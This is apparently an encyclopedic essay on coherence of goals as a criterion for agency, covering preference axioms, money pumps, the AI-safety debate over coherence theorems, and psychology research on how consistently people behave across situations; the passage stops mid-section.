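# Coherence of goals across contexts as a criterion for agency

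## What it means for an agent to have one goal across contexts

In philosophy, economics and research on artificial intelligence, an agent is a system whose behaviour people can usefully explain by the goals it pursues. A goal is a state of affairs, or a ranking of states of affairs, that the system's behaviour tends to bring about or that the system represents and acts on. Many theories of agency also assume that an agent has one goal, or one stable ranking of goals, and keeps it across situations.

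Suppose a travel assistant, which could be a person or a program, books the same train journey for an office every day. It can buy a cheap ticket, which costs $40 for a five-hour trip, or a fast one, which costs $120 for a two-hour trip. It buys the cheap ticket on Monday and the fast one on Tuesday, although the tickets and prices are the same on both days. This is a preference reversal, which means choosing A over B in one context and B over A in another when neither option has changed. Context here means anything about the situation in which a choice is made other than the value of the options themselves, such as the wording of the request, the task, the other tickets on the screen or the audience.

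An assistant can care about both price and speed and still be coherent, so long as it trades one for the other at a consistent rate. The fast ticket costs $80 more and saves three hours, or about $27 an hour. An assistant that values an hour at less than that will buy the cheap ticket every day, and one that values it at more will always buy the fast one. This assistant bought the cheap ticket on Monday and the fast one on Tuesday, so no single value explains both purchases. When prices are the same on both days, the inconsistency wastes nothing. But if Tuesday's fast ticket had cost $160, the assistant would have spent $200 and seven hours over the two days, when buying fast on Monday and cheap on Tuesday would have taken the same time and cost $40 less. Coherence of goals means weighing goals against one another in much the same way across contexts, so that one action does not defeat the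 purpose of another.

### From preferences to a utility function

A preference is a comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), it is also subjective, in that it belongs to the individual or collective doing the evaluating. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies this vocabulary to AI. It calls anything that interacts with its environment an agent whenever it is useful to describe that thing as pursuing goals, so a robot can be an agent while it runs and a piece of metal when someone recycles it. It describes an agent's goals as an ordering of outcomes. Anyone who knows the whole ordering can work out the agent's actions, except where options tie, and anyone who sees the actions can infer the ordering.

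That two-way translation works only if the ordering is complete and transitive. If the example included a third ticket, a refundable one that costs $80 and takes four hours, completeness would require the assistant to prefer one ticket or rate the two equal for every pair among the three. Transitivity would require that if the assistant rates the cheap ticket at least as good as the refundable one, and the refundable one at least as good as the fast one, it also rates the cheap one at least as good as the fast one.

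Preferences can easily be incomplete. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four, and some considerations may have no common measure. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the assistant were exactly indifferent between the cheap option and the fast one, a one-dollar discount on either would make it prefer that one, but if it couldn't compare money with hours, it would still have no preference after the discount. Either condition could lead to Monday's and Tuesday's purchases without any change in the assistant's preferences.

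The best-known argument for transitivity, the money pump, goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose the assistant prefers cheap to refundable, refundable to fast, and fast to cheap, and will pay a dollar for any swap it prefers. Starting with the cheap ticket, it pays a dollar for the fast one, another for the refundable one, and a third to get the cheap one back, so it has lost three dollars and gained nothing. The argument assumes that some payment is always worth making for the next swap, however many came before, but an assistant that kept count might stop. An agent also doesn't have to be very stupid to have cyclic preferences. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, three boxes each hold a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. A buyer finds the first box better than the second for its red ball, the second better than the third for its green ball, and the third better than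 the first for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the other balls equally attractive.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For an assistant that ranks cheap above refundable above fast, 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 7 and 1, because only the order matters here. If the assistant also ranked fast above cheap, no numbers would fit, because cheap would need a higher number than itself. When preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, a utility function always exists. Korinek and Balwit warn that people pursue several values that are in tension with one another, with a balance that shifts over time, so they may behave in ways that no utility function fits.

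An observer can also start from the purchases and infer the preferences. A preference inferred this way, from what a system chooses rather than what it says, is called a revealed preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of the method, X counts as at least as good as Y if the chooser picks X from some set that also contains Y. By that rule, Monday's purchase implies that cheap is at least as good as fast, and Tuesday's implies the reverse, so the assistant counts as indifferent between them. The weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistency, forbids a chooser who has picked X when Y was available from later picking Y and rejecting X. If each purchase shows everything the assistant would have accepted that day, the two purchases violate this axiom.

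### How a limited agent comes to look inconsistent

The ideal chooser of economic theory knows the options, has a stable system of preferences and can compute which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing this chooser with one whose rationality fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. He saw no evidence that people carry out the ideal calculations in choices of any complexity. Decision-making under limits of time, information, memory and computation is usually called bounded rationality. According to Competition Policy International, the term first appeared in 1957, when Simon collected his papers in a book.

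Simon's chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory using an aspiration level, such as an acceptable price of $15,000 for someone selling a house. The chooser looks at options one after another and takes the first that meets this level. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Choosing this way can greatly shorten the search. Simon tried a search of this kind on two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

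Suppose the travel assistant follows such a rule and buys the first ticket it finds that costs under $130 and takes less than six hours. Both tickets qualify. If the booking site lists the cheaper one first on Monday and the faster one first on Tuesday, the assistant buys a different ticket each day, even though its rule hasn't changed. Simon remarked that without a theory of the order in which a chess player examines moves, it is hard to predict which of several winning moves the player will choose.

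Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of work on satisficing, or settling for good enough. They found that it typically does worse than optimising when the chooser can put probabilities on the outcomes (risk), but can be highly effective when the chooser cannot (uncertainty).

Simon also argued, more radically, that an agent may have no weights for trading one goal against another. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may only set a minimum for each. An assistant built that way has no price per hour. An observer computes the $27 figure from its purchases, and the assistant has no complete ranking of options from which those purchases could depart.

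### Four explanations of the two tickets

An observer who has only the two receipts could attribute them to random noise, different goals on different days, a mistake in pursuing one goal, or information learned on the day that changed what the tickets were worth. More observations can distinguish between these explanations.

Noise is the simplest explanation to check, by having the assistant make the same purchase on fifty Mondays and fifty Tuesdays. If its choices vary by chance, it will buy the fast ticket about equally often on both days, and its choices will get closer to an equal split as the two tickets get closer in value.

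If the assistant's ticket choices differ between Mondays and Tuesdays for months, that is evidence against noise. The assistant may be pursuing low prices on Mondays and speed on Tuesdays. If so, as the price of the fast ticket rises, the assistant should stop buying it at one consistent price on Mondays and another on Tuesdays, even when it has plenty of time and sees the tickets in the same order. If the difference disappears when the site sorts both lists the same way, or when the assistant has more time to compare, then the assistant has a single goal that the list order or lack of time kept it from pursuing consistently.

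With people, researchers can also ask the chooser about the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a violation of a rule of choice as a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding what the rule and the choice imply. They offered participants six such rules, including transitivity, and told them that a rule they accepted might later be used to make a paid choice for them. Participants accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time, and deliberately perverse versions of them about 10 per cent of the time. They then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When shown a conflict between a rule they had accepted and their lottery choice, participants changed the choice in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and kept both in just over a third.

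These averages combine rules with very different results. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) analyzed the same data rule by rule and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that removing an option the person did not pick should not change the choice. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second of these, with smaller effects. The travel assistant breaks the simplest rule, to choose the same way whenever the same pair comes up, which was not one of the two. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people overlook violations of complicated rules, but that hardly explains the result for such a simple one. More likely, some participants were indifferent or liked to vary their choices, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's design could not detect either. Declining to correct a reversal is therefore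 only weak evidence that a person has two goals.

On the information explanation, the options differed between the two days. Perhaps on Tuesday the booking site warned of a strike on the slow line, so the cheap ticket was now for a train that might not run. The economist Amartya Sen's best-known case has this form. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than stay at home, but stays at home when the same acquaintance offers tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about the acquaintance from the longer menu. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, points out that the reversal disappears if the man sees both menus at once, or may revise his first answer after seeing the second offer. The matching test for the assistant is to show it the strike warning on Monday. If it then buys the fast ticket, its beliefs changed between the two days but its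 goal did not. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction and fashion fit this pattern, with preferences staying stable while only prices and incomes change, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that every change of preference can be explained this way.

Some reversals make sense even when the agent has learned nothing new. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes an apple when there is an orange beside it, because then she is not taking the last piece of fruit. An observer who did not know about her manners would call her inconsistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes more generally that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

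### Goals as a tool of prediction

If an agent's choices alone cannot settle what its goals are, an observer has to attribute goals to it and test how well they predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of mind on this approach. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting a system, which work from its physics, its design, or its beliefs and desires. He calls the third the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. For Dennett, a system really does have beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

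Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room to argue that accurate predictions aren't enough to make something an intentional system. If we suppose that the lectern wants above all to stay where it is, we can predict its behavior perfectly. But the intentional stance adds nothing here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to get a prediction at all.

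The lectern also shows why the stance presupposes some consistency. An observer who sees Monday's receipt and attributes a desire for low prices will be wrong about Tuesday. The observer can switch to a desire for speed, but if every purchase needs a new desire, chosen after the event, the attributions add no more predictive power than they did for the lectern. Attributing a goal is useful when it also predicts behavior on occasions other than those that suggested it. Dennett therefore starts by assuming perfect rationality, with no contradictory beliefs, and revises downward as needed. Where people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, he says, the method doesn't clearly settle what they believe and want. He concludes that in such cases there is no fact about exactly which desires the person has. A stricter realist would reply that there is such a fact, but the method fails to find it.

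An observer who needs only rough predictions can apply the stance to a less consistent system. In chess, the stance seldom predicts the opponent's exact next move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen serious ones. Similarly, an observer who can't predict whether the assistant will favour price or speed tomorrow may still be sure that it won't buy a ticket that is both slower and more expensive than another on sale. This pattern is real, and goals explain it, even though the assistant has no steady way of weighing one goal against the other. Whether the pattern is enough for agency is open to dispute, and Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, would require more. For AI systems, the question is whether a definition of agency should require coherent goals across contexts and, if so, how much coherence and of what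 kind.

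## Why some goal can be fitted to any behaviour

If every capable system ended up with coherent goals, a definition of agency would hardly need to require them. Many people in AI safety have argued that this will happen, because an agent that does not choose as if it had a single utility function will sometimes throw away things it values, and a capable agent will avoid doing so. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2007 and 2008, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) splits it into three premises: that someone can lead an agent into a guaranteed loss through a series of trades if its preferences break certain axioms, that advanced AI will not be open to this, and that knowing a system behaves as if it maximised a utility function helps people predict what it will do. Critics have disputed each premise.

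### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The axioms come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It extends utility functions from certain outcomes to lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with given probabilities. A ticket for a train with a 10 per cent chance of cancellation is a lottery in this sense. Two of the theorem's four axioms are completeness and transitivity, which now have to hold for lotteries as well as for certain outcomes. The other two are new:

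- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. For any Z and any probability p between 0 and 1, it prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

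Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value the agent always maximises. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

When the options include lotteries, the size of the numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose an assistant ranks the cheap ticket above the refundable one and the refundable one above the fast one. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking as well as 100, 7 and 1 do. Now suppose the assistant also finds the refundable ticket as good as a coin toss between the other two. Then 3, 2 and 1 still fit, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. But 100, 7 and 1 do not, because the coin toss would be worth 50.5 and the refundable ticket only 7.

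An agent that breaks an axiom has no utility function of this kind, but the theorem does not imply that the agent is unintelligent or will suffer losses. Predicting that capable agents will obey the axioms therefore requires a separate argument that breaking them leaves an agent worse off.

### Money pumps

The usual way to show this is a money pump, like the one in which the travel assistant with cyclic preferences lost three dollars. In Omohundro's version, which appears in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so keeps taking taxis round the loop. At $1 a ride, the traveller loses $3 on each circuit and ends up back at the start, even though no one is swindling them.

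Money pumps do not cover all four axioms, though, because according to Bales nobody has produced one for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that dreads some outcome so much that it will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of it, a 1 per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk and so on without end. The agent lowers its risk with each penny and never faces a guaranteed loss. Bales doubts that an advanced AI would have to avoid behaving like this. So the first premise fails as it stands, although a weaker version might be true.

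### A utility function for any history

Rohin Shah's objection concerns the value of the conclusion, even for an agent that satisfies every axiom. Take any system and write down its policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history of observations and actions. Then define a utility function that gives 1 to each action the system would take and 0 to every other:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

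Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any system maximises some utility function. One such function gives 1 to whatever the system does at each step and less to anything else. Another gives 1 to the whole history that the system actually produces and 0 to every other history.

If any goal is allowed, the travel assistant is perfectly coherent, since its goal can be a cheap ticket on Monday and a fast one on Tuesday. Dennett's lectern maximises utility if its goal is to stand still. Even the traveller with the taxi bill may have wanted a tour of the Bay Area and paid three dollars for it. This is more plausible than it sounds, because people often pay to fly to Paris and pay again to fly home, and nobody thinks the airline has money-pumped them.

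The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not rule out fitting a goal to any behaviour. Its independence and continuity axioms apply to choices between lotteries, so in a world without chance only the requirement of a consistent ranking remains. An observer who sees a single history can always meet that requirement by ranking that history first.

Shah argued only that intelligence by itself does not show that a system is goal-directed in the sense that worries people. He left open whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

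### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but thinks that Shah's readers draw too strong a conclusion from it. Coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others, so it can matter even if it rules none out. A system may also be in conflict with itself even when an observer can find a goal that fits its behaviour. Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to resolve their disagreement and drive off.

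Her example closest to an AI agent is a program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. The user would now pay $6 instead of $5 and couldn't go to the morning classes. Maybe the program's only goal is to agree to things. But if its goal is for the user to have both money and a good membership, and it weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program, or whoever made it, then has a reason to fix the weights.

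Grace guesses that such repairs usually leave an agent close to where it began. An agent that is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades. It then wastes less and so gets more of what it wants. She therefore expects pressure towards coherence to make agents more goal-directed on average.

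Grace does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, many people still violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, lists conditions under which an agent would reform itself. The agent has to notice the inconsistency in its preferences, stand to lose enough to care, treat the loss as a reason to change its preferences, and be able to change them. Noticing may be the hard part for a system with little time or memory, because the inconsistency may involve many preferences that the system never considers together.

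Grace concedes that an agent can value a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day without being inconsistent by its own standards, so it has no internal pressure to change. The same is true of a travel assistant that really wants speed on Tuesdays and savings on Mondays. Any pressure has to come from the office that pays for the tickets. If the office values an hour equally on all days, the assistant's habit loses it money or time, so the office has a reason to retrain or replace the assistant.

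### Limiting what the goal can be about

Shah's construction works because it can assign utility to anything, including individual actions. John Wentworth and David Lorell rule this out in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) by assigning utility only to the state of the world at some final time.

A robot might be able to move from any room of a house to any other, yet always stay where it starts. If only the room in which it ends the day has value, and the robot is choosing well, then staying in the kitchen when it could go to the hall means that the kitchen is worth at least as much as the hall. When it starts in the hall, it stays there too, so the hall must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of rooms, so the only goal about final location that fits the robot's behaviour is the trivial one of valuing all rooms equally.

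Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy is in this position exactly when inconsistent choices connect all the final states, directly or through a chain. Their proof covers only a world without uncertainty, but it does not assume that the robot chooses perfectly. If the robot only comes close to the best outcome, its inconsistent choices imply that the rooms are close to equal in value. If rewards can also depend on what the robot does during the day, any behaviour again fits some goal.

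### Agents that cannot compare their options

Alternatively, the robot may be unable to compare the rooms, and so have no reason to leave the one it is in. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, centres a criticism on this kind of incomparability in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim that an agent without a utility function is liable to make dominated choices. A choice is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He found that none of the theorems supports the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern dominated choices. Dutch book arguments, in which someone accepts a set of bets that must lose money overall, constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

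Money-pump arguments might still justify the axioms. But the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives the most careful versions, assumes completeness in his arguments for the other three axioms, so those arguments depend on it. Thornley gives the example of an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. If it starts with the egg and the dollar, it may swap them for the album, since it doesn't prefer what it has. It may then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer than when it started.

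The agent's preferences allow both swaps but don't force either. Thornley therefore suggests a rule that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent can keep the album but will refuse the egg alone. Thornley shows that the rule protects the agent against every money pump for completeness. He also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, so long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can work out what it would do at each later step. Such an agent would foresee and avoid any position in which every remaining option was worse than one it had turned down.

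This agent has no utility function, yet it never works against itself. Its choice between the album and the bare egg depends on what it turned down earlier, which is part of the context. So an agent's choices can vary with context without defeating each other's purposes. An observer who insists that such an agent compare every pair of options will easily misjudge it. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare can make a fully rational person look boundedly rational, and developers usually collect the preference data for aligning AI systems this way.

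Some readers of Thornley's post objected to its title because theorems about coherent preferences plainly exist. Others thought the rule undermined his argument. They argued that decision theory is about what agents do, and that an agent that stands by its earlier choices will look as if it has a complete ranking. Thornley replied that the trades do not show a complete ranking. An agent that swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, and then keeps the album, has shown only that it does not prefer the egg to the album. Its trades do not show what it would do if its first choice were between the album and the egg alone.

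Thornley pointed out that coherence arguments yield no predictions until someone specifies what the preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. It has a reason to stop if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting just what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. Wentworth and Lorell disagree with Thornley about incomplete preferences, but they agree with him on this point, holding that coherence always concerns utility over a specific kind of thing.

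Their disagreement is about whether an agent with gaps in its preferences would leave them open. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) models such an agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If only those changes are on offer, they stay with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract beforehand under which John lets the first change through with some probability and David lets the second through with another. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. On this argument, agents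 with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, and that the contract may fail if they disagree about which offers are likely. Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid dominated plans. His agent compares whole plans and follows any acceptable one that no other plan dominated at an earlier point. He proves that this agent avoids sure losses even under uncertainty. Such an agent could accept anchovy if it knew that pepperoni would come next, which suggests that John and David lose out mainly because they judge each swap on its own.

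Petersen also considers whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if it could compare everything. His example is a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it is going, but it hasn't come to prefer hay. Leaving chance events aside, he proves that agents that do not know which choices lie ahead close no gaps in their preferences unless new options appear, and that even then there is a permanent limit on how many gaps can close.

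Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, not how it decides. But Thornley's narrower claim, that no theorem rules out an agent that lacks a utility function and avoids every sure loss, holds up well. Whether training tends to produce agents like that or ones with complete rankings is an empirical question.

### Rational, perverse and indifferent planners

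Everyone in this debate imagines an agent that is fairly good at getting what it wants. If the agent also makes mistakes, an observer has to infer both its goal and how it pursues that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does little to constrain the two.

They represent the goal as a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and turns it into a policy, and all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion is in p. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) is the policy that the agent actually follows. For a travel assistant that buys the cheap ticket every day, at least these three pairs fit:

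| Planner | Reward for each ticket | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | Cheap 1, fast 0 | Cheap |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | Cheap −1, fast 0 | Cheap |
| Indifferent: buys the cheap ticket whatever the reward | Cheap 0, fast 0 | Cheap |

Every reward function R fits the observed policy, because one can define a planner that turns R into that policy. Watching the assistant for longer won't rule out any reward function, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows the whole policy.

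When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so a program that produces a fitting pair needs only a short addition to produce the policy. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three pairs in the table come close to that minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a few short instructions. The rational planner's reward function, which gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, is the same as Shah's construction.

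A pair that people would find reasonable is probably longer, since it has to record which actions are mistakes and how big those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people actually want has to quantify that bias and many others. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and individuals sometimes change their minds about it. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

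Their result about opposites is firmer. If we negate the reward function in any reasonable pair and change the planner to treat every reward as its negative, the new pair fits the behaviour exactly as well and is about as simple. Both results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair had the shortest description, but they would already need to know which pair that was.

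An observer can predict the assistant's purchases equally well with either pair. But the choice of pair matters for helping the assistant get what it wants, because the first describes something that wants to save money and the second describes something that wants to spend it. If a helper makes no assumption about the planner, then whatever the helper does, for some reward function it will fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

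People constantly judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah described research on a method that infers a person's reward function without assuming that their biases are known. It models the person as a reward function combined with what he called a "planning module". Armstrong and Mindermann mention an early attempt that starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts it to fit an agent whose errors are systematic.

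### Goals that make predictions

A claim that a system has one goal has no content if the person making it can decide what the goal is about after seeing the behaviour. Suppose someone claims that the travel assistant values an hour at $40. This goal depends on money and travel time, not on the day of the week. The assistant's purchase of the slow ticket on Monday counts against the claim, because the fast ticket costs only $27 for each hour it saves, so the assistant should have bought it on both days. The person can reply that the assistant only cares about speed on Tuesdays, but that is a different goal, and supporting it requires evidence from purchases on other Mondays and Tuesdays.

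Deciding which outcomes to count takes judgement. If outcomes include every detail of history, some goal fits any behaviour. But sensible agents look inconsistent when too few details are included. For example, a polite guest who takes an apple when there are several but leaves the last one seems inconsistent to an observer who counts only fruit. Because observers decide what to include, some researchers treat agency itself as relative to an observer's frame of reference.

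The observer also needs to describe the agent's limits in advance, because any goal can be reconciled with any behaviour if the observer is free enough in choosing assumptions about how the agent plans. If the assistant looks only at the first two tickets on a list, the observer should say so before using that limit to explain a purchase that doesn't seem to fit the goal.

The goal has to predict something new. An observer could estimate the price the assistant puts on an hour from its purchases on one booking site, then predict what it will buy on another site, when choosing between coaches, or when the manager is watching. Shah's utility function can't make such predictions, because it gives a 1 to whatever the assistant does next, and nobody can tell what that is until the assistant has done it. The indifferent planner doesn't help an observer who has seen only part of the policy either,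 because a list of past purchases implies nothing about a new site. A single price for an hour gives a prediction for the new site, which can turn out to be wrong. The same test applies to people, and to the utility functions that researchers fit to the choices of language models, as in *Utility Engineering* (2025).

Even a perfect record of prediction would not rule out the perverse planner with the opposite reward, because that hypothesis predicts the same purchases on every site. To rule it out, an observer has to assume that the assistant is trying to get what it wants and not its opposite. Most people make that assumption without noticing, and it is safe for ordinary purposes, but no amount of purchase data could establish it.

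## How consistent people are across settings and budgets

People are the clearest examples of agents, so any definition of agency that excludes most of them is wrong. Psychologists and economists have spent almost a century measuring how well people's behavior in one setting predicts their behavior in another, and their results limit how much coherence a definition can require.

### Chances to cheat, lie and steal

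In the 1920s many American schools tried to teach pupils traits such as honesty, expecting that a child who learned to be honest in class would be honest elsewhere. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and the psychologist Mark May tested that assumption in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). According to Fairchild's (2006) history of the project, they tested 10,865 pupils for an average of four hours each. The pupils came from 23 groups, including village schools, expensive private schools, an orphanage and schools in crowded city districts.

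Hartshorne and May put the children in situations where they could cheat, lie or steal, seemingly without being caught. In one test, pupils took a vocabulary quiz, and the researchers secretly copied their papers. At a later lesson the pupils marked their own papers with an answer key, and the researchers used the copies to see who had changed an answer. In another test, children had to solve a wooden puzzle with their eyes shut. The odds of solving it three times running without peeping were 1 in 4,096. To test stealing, the researchers gave each child a box of puzzles containing a dime that seemed to belong to a different puzzle. They had numbered the boxes by seat, so they knew who had kept the dime. Children could also cheat in athletic contests, party games and homework, and could lie when asked afterwards whether they had cheated.

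The children's conduct on one test was a poor guide to their conduct on another. The average correlation between different tests was only about 0.2, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the children in the same order and 0 that a child's result on one test didn't help predict the result on the other. Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait, and that children respond to particular situations. May thought that habits carry over only between situations that have something in common. The children's limited consistency was present before the fifth grade and grew little by the eighth.

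*Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* lists Hartshorne and May's study among four that have done most to support the claim that situations, not personal characteristics, determine what people do. But a child can lack the trait of honesty without having incoherent goals. Suppose a girl changes her answers on the quiz and leaves the dime in the box. She may badly want a good mark and care little about ten cents, or she may think that taking money hurts someone and changing an answer doesn't. Either way, a single ranking of outcomes would explain both acts. Hartshorne and May recorded conduct and set motives aside as a separate problem, so their correlations show that the label "honest" is a weak predictor of what a child will do, but not that the children had incoherent goals.

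### Averages and if-then patterns

In his well-known book *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed research on many traits and found that measures of a trait seldom correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. If so, describing someone as honest, punctual or aggressive does little to predict what they will do next.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been expecting too much of single acts. One exam question is a poor measure of a student's mathematical ability, but that doesn't mean the ability doesn't exist. Epstein had people record their feelings and behaviour each day. One day's record predicted another's only weakly, but averages over many days agreed closely with averages over many other days.

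A standard formula shows how large this effect can be. If any two single tests correlate at r, then the average of k tests correlates with the average of k other tests at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single tests correlate at 0.2, averages of ten tests correlate at 0.71, and averages of twenty at 0.83. The weak correlations that Hartshorne and May found are therefore compatible with real, lasting differences in children's overall honesty. Averaging helps much less in predicting a single act. Even children's true long-run averages would correlate at only about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with their conduct on one new test, leaving four-fifths of the variation between children unexplained. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) accordingly concludes that the situation side is right about what people do at a given moment and the trait side is right about how they typically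 act over long periods.

Mischel and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that Epstein's averages showed stability over time rather than consistency across situations. The travel assistant that buys a cheap ticket every Monday and a fast one every Tuesday illustrates the difference, because its weekly average never changes but its preference reverses between the two days.

Mischel later argued that the variation in a person's behaviour across situations could itself be stable. In 1995, he and Yuichi Shoda reported on children at a summer camp. Over several weeks, observers had recorded what each child did in situations such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive on average, even though one lashed out mainly when teased and the other mainly when warned. These patterns tended to recur across separate sets of occasions, more clearly for some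 kinds of behaviour than for others. Mischel and Shoda described them as "if this situation, then this behaviour" patterns and attributed them to a lasting system of goals, expectations and feelings, different parts of which become active in different situations.

An observer who knows a child's pattern of responses can make predictions that could turn out wrong, which wouldn't be possible with a goal that fits any behaviour. But a bare list of situations and responses doesn't help predict what the child will do in a situation that isn't on it. Suppose a boy fights with children who tease him and is meek with adults who warn him, in both cases to protect his standing in the group. An observer who knew this could guess how he would respond if a much older boy teased him. The boy's behaviour would serve one goal, even though it looks inconsistent when measured as aggression. Other children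 may have only separate habits, and a stable pattern alone doesn't show whether a child has such a goal.

### Contradictory purchases

Economists can get more direct evidence of people's goals by watching them spend money, because they can change the prices and see what people give up to get something else. Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears and spends $10 a day.

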